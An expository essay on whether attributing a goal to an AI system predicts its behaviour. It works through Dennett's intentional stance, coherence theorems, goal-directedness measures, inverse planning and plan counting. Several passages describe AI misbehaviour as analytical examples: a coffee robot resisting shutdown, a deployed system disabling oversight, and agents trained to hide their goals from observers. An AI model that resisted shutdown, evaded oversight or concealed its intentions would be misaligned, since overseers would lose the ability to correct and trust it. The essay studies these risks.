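# Does knowing an AI system's goal constrain what it will do?

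## What would it mean for a goal to constrain an AI system?

In AI research, a goal is whatever a system's behaviour aims at. Researchers write it as a target outcome (the coffee is on the desk) or as a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. People who build, use or worry about AI systems often infer from a system's goal that it will do one thing or will never do another. The claim that a system has a particular goal is called a goal attribution, and philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied when one is justified. Whether a justified attribution implies anything about what the system will do is a separate question, and much of the argument about AI risk depends on the answer.

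*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) uses the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to illustrate the worry that a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will try to stop a person from switching it off. This prediction depends on more than the goal. The robot must notice that the person is about to press the switch and understand that it can't deliver coffee without power. It must have some way of interfering and be able to plan well enough to find it. Interfering must serve the goal better than the alternatives, such as passing the errand to a second robot, and none of the robot's other aims, such as obedience, can outweigh the coffee. The robot must also be the sort of system that picks whichever action best serves its goal. If any of these conditions fails, the prediction no longer follows, even though the goal is the same.

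In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives an everyday example with the same structure. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He explains that he is confident of arriving because he assumes that the friend has the goal of getting him to his flight, and also that the friend has two things besides the goal, enough planning ability to get there and knowledge of the city.

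### Five things that people call the system's goal

The coffee story also leaves the word "goal" undefined. People use it for at least five different things, and an argument can go wrong by switching between them.

The plainest is the instruction: "fetch me a coffee", or the standing orders that a company writes for its chatbot. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, groups instructions with the written specifications that guide training. He keeps both apart from what the developers intended, since a specification can have consequences that its writers never wanted. (Their intention is a fact about the developers. It may or may not be a fact about the system.)

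A goal can also be the training objective, the score that training tries to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and feedback, a reward function assigns numbers to states or actions, and the score is the sum of those numbers over time. This score can differ from the specification. Kokotajlo notes that a specification may require honesty while raters reward answers that merely look honest.

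A system may also end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when an agent pursues goals "other than the training reward" (*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, 2025) but remains as capable as before in the kind of situation it trained in. Researchers disagree about what motivations training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, list three rival views of the result: a system that pursues reward for its own sake, a collection of context-dependent habits shaped by reward, or a system with an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

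A third candidate is the system's own report of what it wants. Such reports are awkward evidence even in people, because speech pushes us to declare wants more exact than any we had before we spoke. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of a customer who asks for baked beans and is asked "How many?" With language models, it is also hard to know whose want the report describes. Models readily take the description of a situation as a cue to play a part, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, so the want they report may belong to the part. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) raise the same problem about beliefs, asking whether they belong to the base model, to one instance of it with its own conversation so far, or to a persona the model has taken on.

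The system's choices may suggest yet another goal. If the coffee robot passes a working machine to use the one beside the person who rates it, an observer will start to wonder whether its goal is coffee or a good rating. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference they infer from an agent's choices rather than its statements.

Finally, there are the internal representations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through a grid towards a goal square. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the square's location, as the model represents it, from the model's internal activations. In the simplest arrangement, which Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes for animals, an inner state represents the goal, and the system compares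 that state with its actual situation and acts to reduce the difference. But a system can behave as if it works this way when it doesn't. Okasha's example is the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey and seems to scan the ground and plan its route beforehand. Experiments show that it follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

Each of the five is evidence, of varying quality, about what the system's behaviour aims at, but none is that aim by definition. The argument "We told it to do no harm, so it will do no harm" starts from an instruction, but it needs a premise about what the system's behaviour aims at.

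### Policies, plans, utilities and decision rules

A plan is one course of action from a starting point to a goal, such as going out of the door, turning left and taking the stairs down to the coffee machine. A policy specifies what the system does in every situation it could meet, including situations that never arise. Arghal and colleagues write it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Running a policy from one starting state produces a single path of states and actions, called a trajectory. An observer sees only trajectories, but a claim about what a system would never do is a claim about its policy.

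A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It does not determine an action by itself, because the agent also needs beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and a decision rule for choosing an action based on its utilities and beliefs. The textbook rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the results, and taking the action with the highest total.

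In one of Smolin and Wilder's test cases, a model has to decide whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. Suppose that missing a sick patient has a utility of −2, testing a healthy one has a utility of −1, and the two correct decisions have a utility of 0. If *p* is the probability that the patient is sick, skipping the test has an expected utility of −2*p* and ordering it has an expected utility of −(1 − *p*). Ordering the test is better when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one third. So a model that maximises this same utility function in every case will test a patient whose risk it puts at 40 per cent but not one whose risk it puts at 30 per cent.

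If only the rule changes, to satisficing, the system accepts any option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer that accepts any expected utility above −1 could test or not test either patient, since all four options meet that threshold.

Smolin and Wilder phrase the trade-off to their models in several ways. Sometimes they state how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, and sometimes they only instruct the model to act above a stated probability. If that probability is one third, a system that simply obeyed the instruction would be indistinguishable, on these patients, from one that weighed missed cases against false alarms.

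### The intentional stance

Dennett argues that talking about goals is useful because it lets us predict behaviour, often when nothing else will. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the thing's physical makeup, as a cook roughly does when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we skip the physics and assume that the thing will work as it was designed to. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

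From the intentional stance, one treats a system as a rational agent. One first works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. By default, one assumes it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. One then works out what it ought to want. For people, this starts with final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, such as survival, food and comfort. It also includes instrumental goals, which the agent pursues because it believes they help with something else. Finally, one predicts that the agent will do what furthers its goals, given its beliefs. Dennett adds that this reasoning yields a definite decision in many cases but not all. It works on people, most mammals, and a chess program that declines to take a knight because doing so would lose a rook later.

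For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system about which this strategy yields many reliable predictions. If he is right, a correctly attributed goal always constrains behaviour to some degree, because a system whose behaviour had nothing to do with G would not have G. But the attribution does not establish how much the goal constrains behaviour, or guarantee that the constraint carries over to situations nobody has yet observed.

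Attributing a goal to a system is useful mainly for predicting what it will do in new situations. Shah compares two noughts-and-crosses players. One searches ahead for the best move, assuming its opponent will also play well, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically under the ordinary rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player adapts, but the table player keeps making its old moves, which are now disastrous. "It is trying to win" correctly predicts only the searching player's behaviour under the new rules, and an observer could not have worked out which player that was from records of their ordinary games.

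An obvious worry is that the strategy is too easy. A lectern, Dennett admits, behaves just like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that this tells us nothing we didn't already know about the lectern, since we chose the belief and the desire to fit. (Whether every behaviour fits some goal in this cheap way needs an argument of its own.)

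Others have deeper doubts about the account. Okasha argues that many different goals are consistent with the same behaviour, and that if goals are objective at all, the best hope of grounding them is an inner representation that helps to produce the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a better or worse fit between a formal model and the system it models. Dennett takes a position between these two, holding that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds once adopted is a matter of fact.

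For prediction, the metaphysics seems less pressing than Shah's caution that "it pursues G" can mean two different things. It can mean that G predicts the system's behaviour with high accuracy, or that we know so little about the system that G is the best model we have. The second meaning justifies far less confidence about unfamiliar cases. This difference matters for language models because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes, a change of context easily changes what they appear to believe.

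### Four strengths of constraint

Someone who holds that a goal constrains behaviour may mean any of four things:

- The goal fixes the action. Some chess moves are forced, in Dennett's example: one move is clearly best, usually as the least of the available evils, and anyone who knows that the player wants to win can name it.
- The goal rules actions out. Nobody can list a stock trader's exact orders in advance, but an observer may be very sure that this trader will not buy utilities today.
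- The goal makes some actions more likely than others. A typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them.
- The goal fixes the result but not the route. Yudkowsky cannot guess Garry Kasparov's moves against a lesser grandmaster, yet he expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov. In the car he cannot tell at any junction which way his friend will turn.

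A goal that fixes the action also rules out every other action. Otherwise these claims are fairly independent. A poor chess player who wants to win is very unlikely to resign a won game, but whether he will win is still very uncertain. For the airport passenger, the result is predictable and the individual actions are not. The claims are also refuted by different evidence. A single instance of B refutes "it will never do B", but one odd move is only weak evidence against a claim about likelihoods, and a claim about the result can't be checked until the game ends.

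A system that reliably reaches its goal tends to take an unpredictable route, because it adapts to whatever gets in its way. Okasha reports two marks of goal-directedness from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same endpoint by different paths and from different starting points, and persistence is the ability to compensate for disturbances along the way. A driver with both will still get to the airport when a road is closed, because he will take different turns. That is reassuring if only the arrival matters, but with AI systems the route often matters more. We can be certain that the robot will bring the coffee without knowing whether the coffee will come from somebody else's desk.

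So "does the goal constrain what the system will do?" may have four different answers, even for one system and one goal.

### From goal to action and from action to goal

All four claims go from the goal to the action. An alignment evaluation, a test of whether an AI system will behave as people want, usually has to start with the action. Evaluators watch what the system does, infer a goal, and then predict what it will do in situations where nobody has tested it.

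Predicting what an AI system will do from its past behavior alone, without considering its goal, is risky. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motivation that could each lead a system to do what training rewards. One system wants reward, or influence over what happens in deployment, as a final goal. Another wants that influence only as a means to some unrelated long-term end. A third has only a bundle of proxies that happened to score well in training. Once deployed, the system with the long-term end may try to disable oversight, while the one with the proxies is unlikely to carry out any competent strategy that is far from its training. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* makes the same point about evaluations in general, that two systems can match on almost every ordinary input and still differ in the rare cases that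 matter.

Predicting an action from a goal and inferring a goal from an action both depend on P(*a* | G), the probability that a system with goal G takes action *a*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system has goal G, given that it took action *a*, is proportional to P(*a* | G) × P(G), where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. If three goals all make the observed conduct equally likely, no amount of observing it changes their relative odds. P(*a* | G) also depends on the system's competence. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps failing to reach a target may have the goal but lack the ability.

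To tell the candidate goals apart, an evaluator therefore needs a situation in which they would lead to different actions, and finding one requires inferring actions from goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that heads for the cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Watching it run the same maze again won't help. Swapping in another piece of cheese or offering a different food might, but an experimenter would think of those trials only after working out what a mouse with each goal would do.

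## Can any behaviour be described as the pursuit of some goal?

An experimenter who swaps the mouse's cheese has already assumed that the mouse wants one of a few sensible things. Without such an assumption, the list of possible goals is endless, and at least one will fit whatever the mouse does. Rohin Shah, who compared the two noughts-and-crosses players, describes how to construct such a goal.

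### A utility function for a twitching robot

Any policy that prescribes one action in each situation, however pointless, maximises expected utility for some utility function. Here a situation means the entire history up to that moment. The utility function assigns 1 to a complete history if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy is certain to get 1, which is the highest possible utility.

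Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses a creature that just twitches on the ground. A robot might similarly twitch left, then right, then left again, and do nothing else. This is one of eight possible sequences of three left or right twitches. A utility function that assigns 1 to this sequence and 0 to the other seven makes the robot a perfect maximiser.

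The scoring has to be all or nothing. Suppose instead that the robot earned a point for each correct twitch over ten steps, and that a person will switch it off after the second twitch unless it grabs her hand. Following the policy would earn two points. Grabbing her hand at the second step would lose that step's point but allow eight more correct twitches, for a total of nine. A robot that maximised this total would therefore grab her hand, which the twitching robot never does. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a single grab forfeits the whole score, so twitching is optimal again.

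Nobody could use this utility function to predict the robot, because working out which histories have utility 1 requires already knowing what the policy prescribes. Anyone who knows that can predict the next twitch without the utility function. Past behaviour doesn't help either. After 100 twitches, one function built by the recipe is maximised by twitching left next, another by twitching right, and a third by getting up and leaving the room, and all three fit the record. Shah's recipe does for everything what Dennett does for a single lectern, which he describes as "wanting" to stay at the centre of the civilised world.

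### The coherence arguments

Shah aimed the construction at a popular line of reasoning about advanced AI. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) introduces that reasoning with the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, ending up with the same slice and one penny less. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. The person has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the slice) does better by the person's own standards.

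In a less artificial example from the same essay, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that is expected to save 100 people. Leaving aside options too big for the remaining budget, his choices must fit some consistent price per life. Otherwise, he could save more people with the same budget by moving money from one purchase to another.

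In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley set out how people get from such examples to conclusions about AI. Coherence theorems supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. People then argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies, so it will be possible to represent them that way. They typically add that such systems will look goal-directed, gather resources and resist shutdown.

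Shah's construction rules out the last addition, because the twitching robot is already a maximiser and does none of those things. Grace illustrates the gap with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped any money out of him if he wanted to be in Paris for a while. The pizza eater, too, might have wanted that exact sequence of slices. The hospital example works only because we assume from the start that the administrator cares about lives saved. If he also cared about the order in which he signed the cheques, any pattern of spending could be consistent.

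### Do the theorems exist?

Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that the theorems show what people cite them for. According to the best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those in the pizza example. Independence and continuity govern how preferences extend to gambles. The theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

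Completeness is the assumption most open to challenge. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, because a person who was indifferent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. If this person starts with the egg and the dollar, they could trade both for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but together the trades lose them a dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the person would refuse the egg alone, having already given up the egg with the dollar. He shows that an agent can follow the policy without ever acting against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are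 coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

The drawback of this remedy is that it makes a present choice depend on an option that is no longer available, and each refusal makes the agent behave as if it had settled one more comparison. After enough trades, it could look a lot like an agent with complete preferences. Still, we would have to study AI systems, rather than prove a theorem, to find out whether they will treat past options this way.

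Thornley's claim that an agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as a maximiser is compatible with Shah's claim that anything can be, because Shah is representing the agent's behaviour rather than its preferences. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars captures the preferential gap. A utility function over whole histories can reproduce everything the agent does, but only because it doesn't have to represent what the agent prefers.

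### A force towards goals

Grace grants that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but denies that this settles much. She first objects that Shah's argument is about logical possibility, while the relevant question is about probability. Coherence could make twitching robots very rare without ruling them out.

She also argues that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour. Her example is an assistant that agrees to a $5-a-week gym membership for its user, upgrades to $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and has given up the classes it upgraded for. It may have wanted exactly that sequence, but if it is really driven by preferences for better memberships and for keeping money, weighed differently in each comparison, it is losing something it values.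 Both the system and its makers then have a reason to change it, and competition may also favour systems that waste less. Grace expects such a system to become a more consistent version of what it was, and so more effective at getting what it was after. She thinks it very unlikely to become something that values one particular series of twitches.

This seems right, but it replaces the theorem with an empirical argument. The argument applies only to a system that has preferences in some internal sense, and has them about ordinary things such as money or clicks. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adds that the system must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, and be able to change its own preferences. It grants that the pressure towards coherence may often be too weak to matter. Grace, its primary author, observes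 that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of this pressure. Coherence is also limited by computation, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms.

### Which attributions have content?

Shah's recipe works only if the utility function can refer to anything. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* instead considers utility functions that depend only on the final state of the world. For example, a robot might be able to move from any room to any other at each step but always stay where it is. It stays in the kitchen when it could go to the hall, so if its policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. It also stays in the hall when it could go to the kitchen, so the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. The same reasoning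 applies to every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all rooms are equally good. The robot therefore has no goal about where it ends up, unlike a robot that heads for the kitchen from every room.

The proof assumes a world without chance, and it fails if earlier steps can also be rewarded, since any policy is again optimal when each of its moves earns a large enough reward. Restricting goals to final states also excludes things people care about. An assistant's aim of not lying, for example, concerns how it acts along the way, and a description of the final state may not show whether it lied.

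Another restriction is to favour simple goals. A hundred irregular twitches, each left or right, could have gone 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and Shah's recipe supplies a different utility function for each. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over those functions gives each a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. That is exactly the probability that a robot tossing a fair coin would have produced the same record, so the record can never favour "it has one of these goals" over "it tosses a coin". A goal like "reach the charger" can do better, because a few words cover a record of any length. *Agents and Devices* (2018) builds a test on this sort of comparison. It finds the goal that best explains a system's behaviour, finds the mechanical rule from inputs to actions that best explains it, and calculates how probable each kind of explanation is. (What counts as simple depends partly on the language in which one describes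 the goals.)

The most direct check on a proposed goal is whether it predicts behaviour in situations that weren't used to choose it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) links goal-directedness to the ability to adapt outside the settings a system was trained in. An observer could fit a goal to half of the recorded behaviour and test it on the rest. Shah's function, fitted to the first 50 twitches, would not predict the next 50.

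### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

The assumption "it pursues U" doesn't yet yield a prediction, because the system may be good or bad at it. So for each level of success that is achievable, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids building in any further assumptions about the system. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

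π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(β · E[U | *d′*, *s*])

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is its decision, and β says how strongly expected utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of options. With several decisions, the terms are added up.

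In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting β is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which makes the model mouse also go for the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability the model assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gets log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

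A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time. Assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict which way it turns, so it scores 0. But if utility may depend on the turn itself, as in Shah's construction, a preference for turning left predicts its behaviour perfectly and it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so they measure goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they see little insight in scoring a language model against the text it outputs.

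Their experiments used a grid where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero, even when the method could search for the best-fitting utility function over squares. Restricting goals to states therefore matters, because some behaviour then no longer looks goal-directed. They also enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and looked as if it wanted only those. The best-fitting goal was thus narrower than the true one, an example of the general ambiguity in inferring reward functions from behaviour.

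MEG also covers only the situations that arise. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the world. So although MEG rules out the trivial goals, it doesn't test whether a goal predicts anything new.

### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they criticise MEG with several examples. In one, a mouse moves around a grid that contains no cheese, so every path is optimal and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They object that, under MEG, any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

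The formula gives a different answer. If no decision changes expected utility, π_β is random for every β, so no prediction beats guessing and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because they all score zero. The example does show that a mouse desperate for cheese scores zero in a grid without any. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness that may be missing even when the goal is present. Researchers who measure goal-directedness in language model agents try to address a related problem by estimating the agent's capabilities separately.

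A harder objection is that a goal is difficult to tell from the same goal with one condition added, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour. This happened in the cliff experiment. More trials can distinguish any particular pair of goals, but there will always be goals with finer differences that those trials don't distinguish.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each of which must guess what the other will do. MEG models one agent in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent, and the game-theoretic alternatives become exponentially harder to compute as the number of decisions grows. This limits what anyone can measure in practice, but Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that it doesn't show there is no goal-directedness to measure.

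Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded. But sorting points into two groups is a weak example of having a goal, and networks with different weights can compute the same thing. Feeding each network some points from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. Arghal and colleagues had more success with probes on a model's activations.

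Every score still depends on the observer's choices, including which outcomes count and which situations to sample. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done. Once the observer's choices are fixed, however, the score is a fact, just as a car's speed is a fact once we choose what to measure it against. Anyone who computes MEG for the mouse with the same utility function will get 0.19. An evaluator who reports that a model has a goal should therefore also report which outcomes they considered and which situations they sampled.

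Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations with other agents than attribute goals to them. They concede that the way people use AI will drift away from what was simulated. Someone then has to predict behaviour that nobody has observed, and a record from a simulation, like the record of 100 twitches, can continue in any number of ways.

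## How many courses of action fit one goal?

Knowing a system's goal narrows down what it will do next, and in a simple enough world we can calculate by how much. For example, suppose a robot on an unbounded grid moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. Its goal is to reach the square three to the right and three up from where it starts.

### Routes on a grid

There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves. The robot needs at least six moves to reach its goal, and a six-move route must have three moves right and three moves up. Those moves can come in 20 orders. Someone who knows the goal and that the robot always takes a shortest route can therefore rule out all but 20 of the 4,096 sequences.

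Information theorists measure such a reduction in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking out one sequence from 4,096 takes 12 bits, and picking one from 20 takes about 4.3, so knowing the goal provides about 7.7 of the 12 bits.

The missing 4.3 bits concern only the order of the moves. An observer knows that the robot will never move left or down, will go up exactly three times, and will arrive after six moves. But each move, taken on its own, is as likely to be up as right.

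If the goal is instead the square six to the right, there is only one shortest route, and the observer can predict every move. The robot, its decision rule and the distance are all the same as before. How much freedom a goal leaves thus depends on where the goal lies and what surrounds it. (Walls that left only one corridor to the diagonal goal would make that route just as predictable.)

These counts also depend on the robot taking a shortest route. If routes up to 50% longer are allowed, the diagonal goal has 500 routes and the straight one has 61, counting only routes that end as soon as the robot arrives.

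In more realistic planning problems, the numbers are far larger. In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) counted the plans for benchmark tasks from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. For each task, they took the shortest plan length they could find from existing records and planning programs. Among the tasks whose plans they could count, the median had more than 100 plans within that length. When plans could be up to 50% longer, the median was over a million and the maximum over 10²¹. The tasks whose plans no program could count within half an hour probably had even more.

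But a goal with a vast number of plans can still determine particular actions. In a toy example from the same paper, a researcher's goal is to give a conference talk in at most four steps. She can wake up, get ready, go to the conference and give the talk, or she can skip getting ready. Waking up is in every plan, getting ready is in half of them, and continuing to sleep is in none. If she succeeds, we can infer from her goal that she will wake up, but not whether she will get ready. Planning researchers call an action that occurs in every plan a landmark. Speck and colleagues prove that identifying landmarks is computationally hard in general, even when the task description is complete.

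### From the move back to the goal

Now suppose that an observer doesn't know whether the robot has the diagonal goal or the straight one, considers them equally likely, and assumes that it chooses at random among the shortest routes. The robot's first move is to the right. That move had a probability of 1/2 under the diagonal goal and 1 under the straight goal, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the diagonal goal is now

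(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

If the robot had moved up, the observer would have been certain of the diagonal goal.

On average, seeing the first move gives an observer 0.31 bits of information about the goal. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the goal. The robot moves right three times in four, which leaves 0.92 bits, and otherwise moves up, which leaves none, so the average left is 0.69 bits. Learning the goal also gives an observer 0.31 bits about the first move, on average. An observer who doesn't know the goal has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the move. Learning the goal leaves one bit if it is diagonal and none if it is straight, an average of 0.5 bits. The information gained is always the same in both directions, and is called mutual information.

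In individual cases, predicting the action from the goal can still be easier or harder than inferring the goal from the action. A robot with the straight goal is certain to move right, but an observer who sees it move right must still allow a one-in-three chance that it has the other goal. A robot with the diagonal goal has an even chance of moving up, and if it does, the observer can be certain of its goal.

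Training can also change how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained agents on their ordinary reward plus a multiple of the mutual information between goal and action. A positive multiple encourages an agent to reveal its goal, and a negative one encourages hiding it. In two simple games, a second agent that had to infer the goal by watching the first received more reward when the first had learned to share its goal and less when it had learned to hide it. If the mutual information is zero, no observer can guess the goal from the actions better than chance.

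### Inverse planning

The robot example is a small case of inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as a model of how people understand one another. In their example, a woman walking down the street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed and be heading to the next one. The calculation again uses Bayes' rule, with a model of planning giving the probability of the actions under each goal.

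Baker and colleagues showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked them to judge the figures' goals. Models of this kind predicted the answers well. But the researchers stress that inferring a goal from actions has no unique solution without strong prior knowledge of what agents tend to want.

The planning model must allow for mistakes by the agent, or one clumsy step would rule out the true goal. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which makes better actions exponentially more likely. The formula that MacDermott and colleagues fitted to their mouse has this form. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses path costs in place of expected utility, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−βQ). Here Q is the estimated cost of the shortest path to the goal that starts with that action, and β again measures how strongly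 the agent prefers better options.

On the grid, a good first move starts a route of six moves and a bad one starts a route of eight. With β = 1, a robot with the diagonal goal has a 44 per cent chance each of moving right or up, and a 6 per cent chance each of moving left or down. A robot with the straight goal moves right 71 per cent of the time and in each other direction about 10 per cent. A first move up raises the diagonal goal's probability to 82 per cent instead of 100, and a first move right lowers it to 38 per cent instead of 33. So what an observer can conclude from a move depends on how competent they assume the robot is.

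The formula also doesn't specify where the candidate goals come from, and an observer who never thinks of the true goal can't infer it. In the experiments in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word they were spelling. The blocks in one puzzle could spell up to about 800 words. The researchers' model considers only a few words at a time. It proposes completions of whatever is already on the stack and drops those that would make the moves look foolish. If the stack spells "ink", the model might propose "pink", but that word stops being plausible once someone puts a "t" on top of the "p". This model matched people's guesses slightly better than exact inference over every possible word did. It also shared some of their mistakes, such as continuing to favor a word that the early moves had misleadingly suggested.

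### Plans that fail

In the Boltzmann model, the agent knows roughly how good each action is but sometimes slips. But many real failures happen because the agent didn't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues studied such failures in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). They used a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer. It needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem.

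A perfect planner with the same goal would not have done this, so an observer who assumes perfect planning would have to conclude that the agent wanted something else. The researchers instead model an agent that explores a limited number of possible states, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then plans again. Both the limit and part of the search are random. Their method correctly infers from the failed run that the agent wanted the blue gem.

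The method's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the guesses of eight people who watched ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.51 for a method based on Boltzmann noise in single actions. One problem with the Boltzmann method is that it treats undoing the last few steps as fairly likely to happen by chance, so it gives too little weight to an agent turning back for a key it had left behind. The comparison was a small pilot, and there were only three gems to choose among.

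If agents can pursue a goal this badly, then the courses of action that fit the goal include more than the plans that would achieve it. Inferring that an agent will save its key because it wants the blue gem requires an assumption about how far ahead the agent looks, as well as one about what it believes.

### Predictable and legible motion

People who work beside a robot need to infer its goal from its motion and its motion from its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) define a property of motion for each inference. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Dragan and colleagues argue that the two properties often conflict, although roboticists had often treated legibility as a by-product of predictability.

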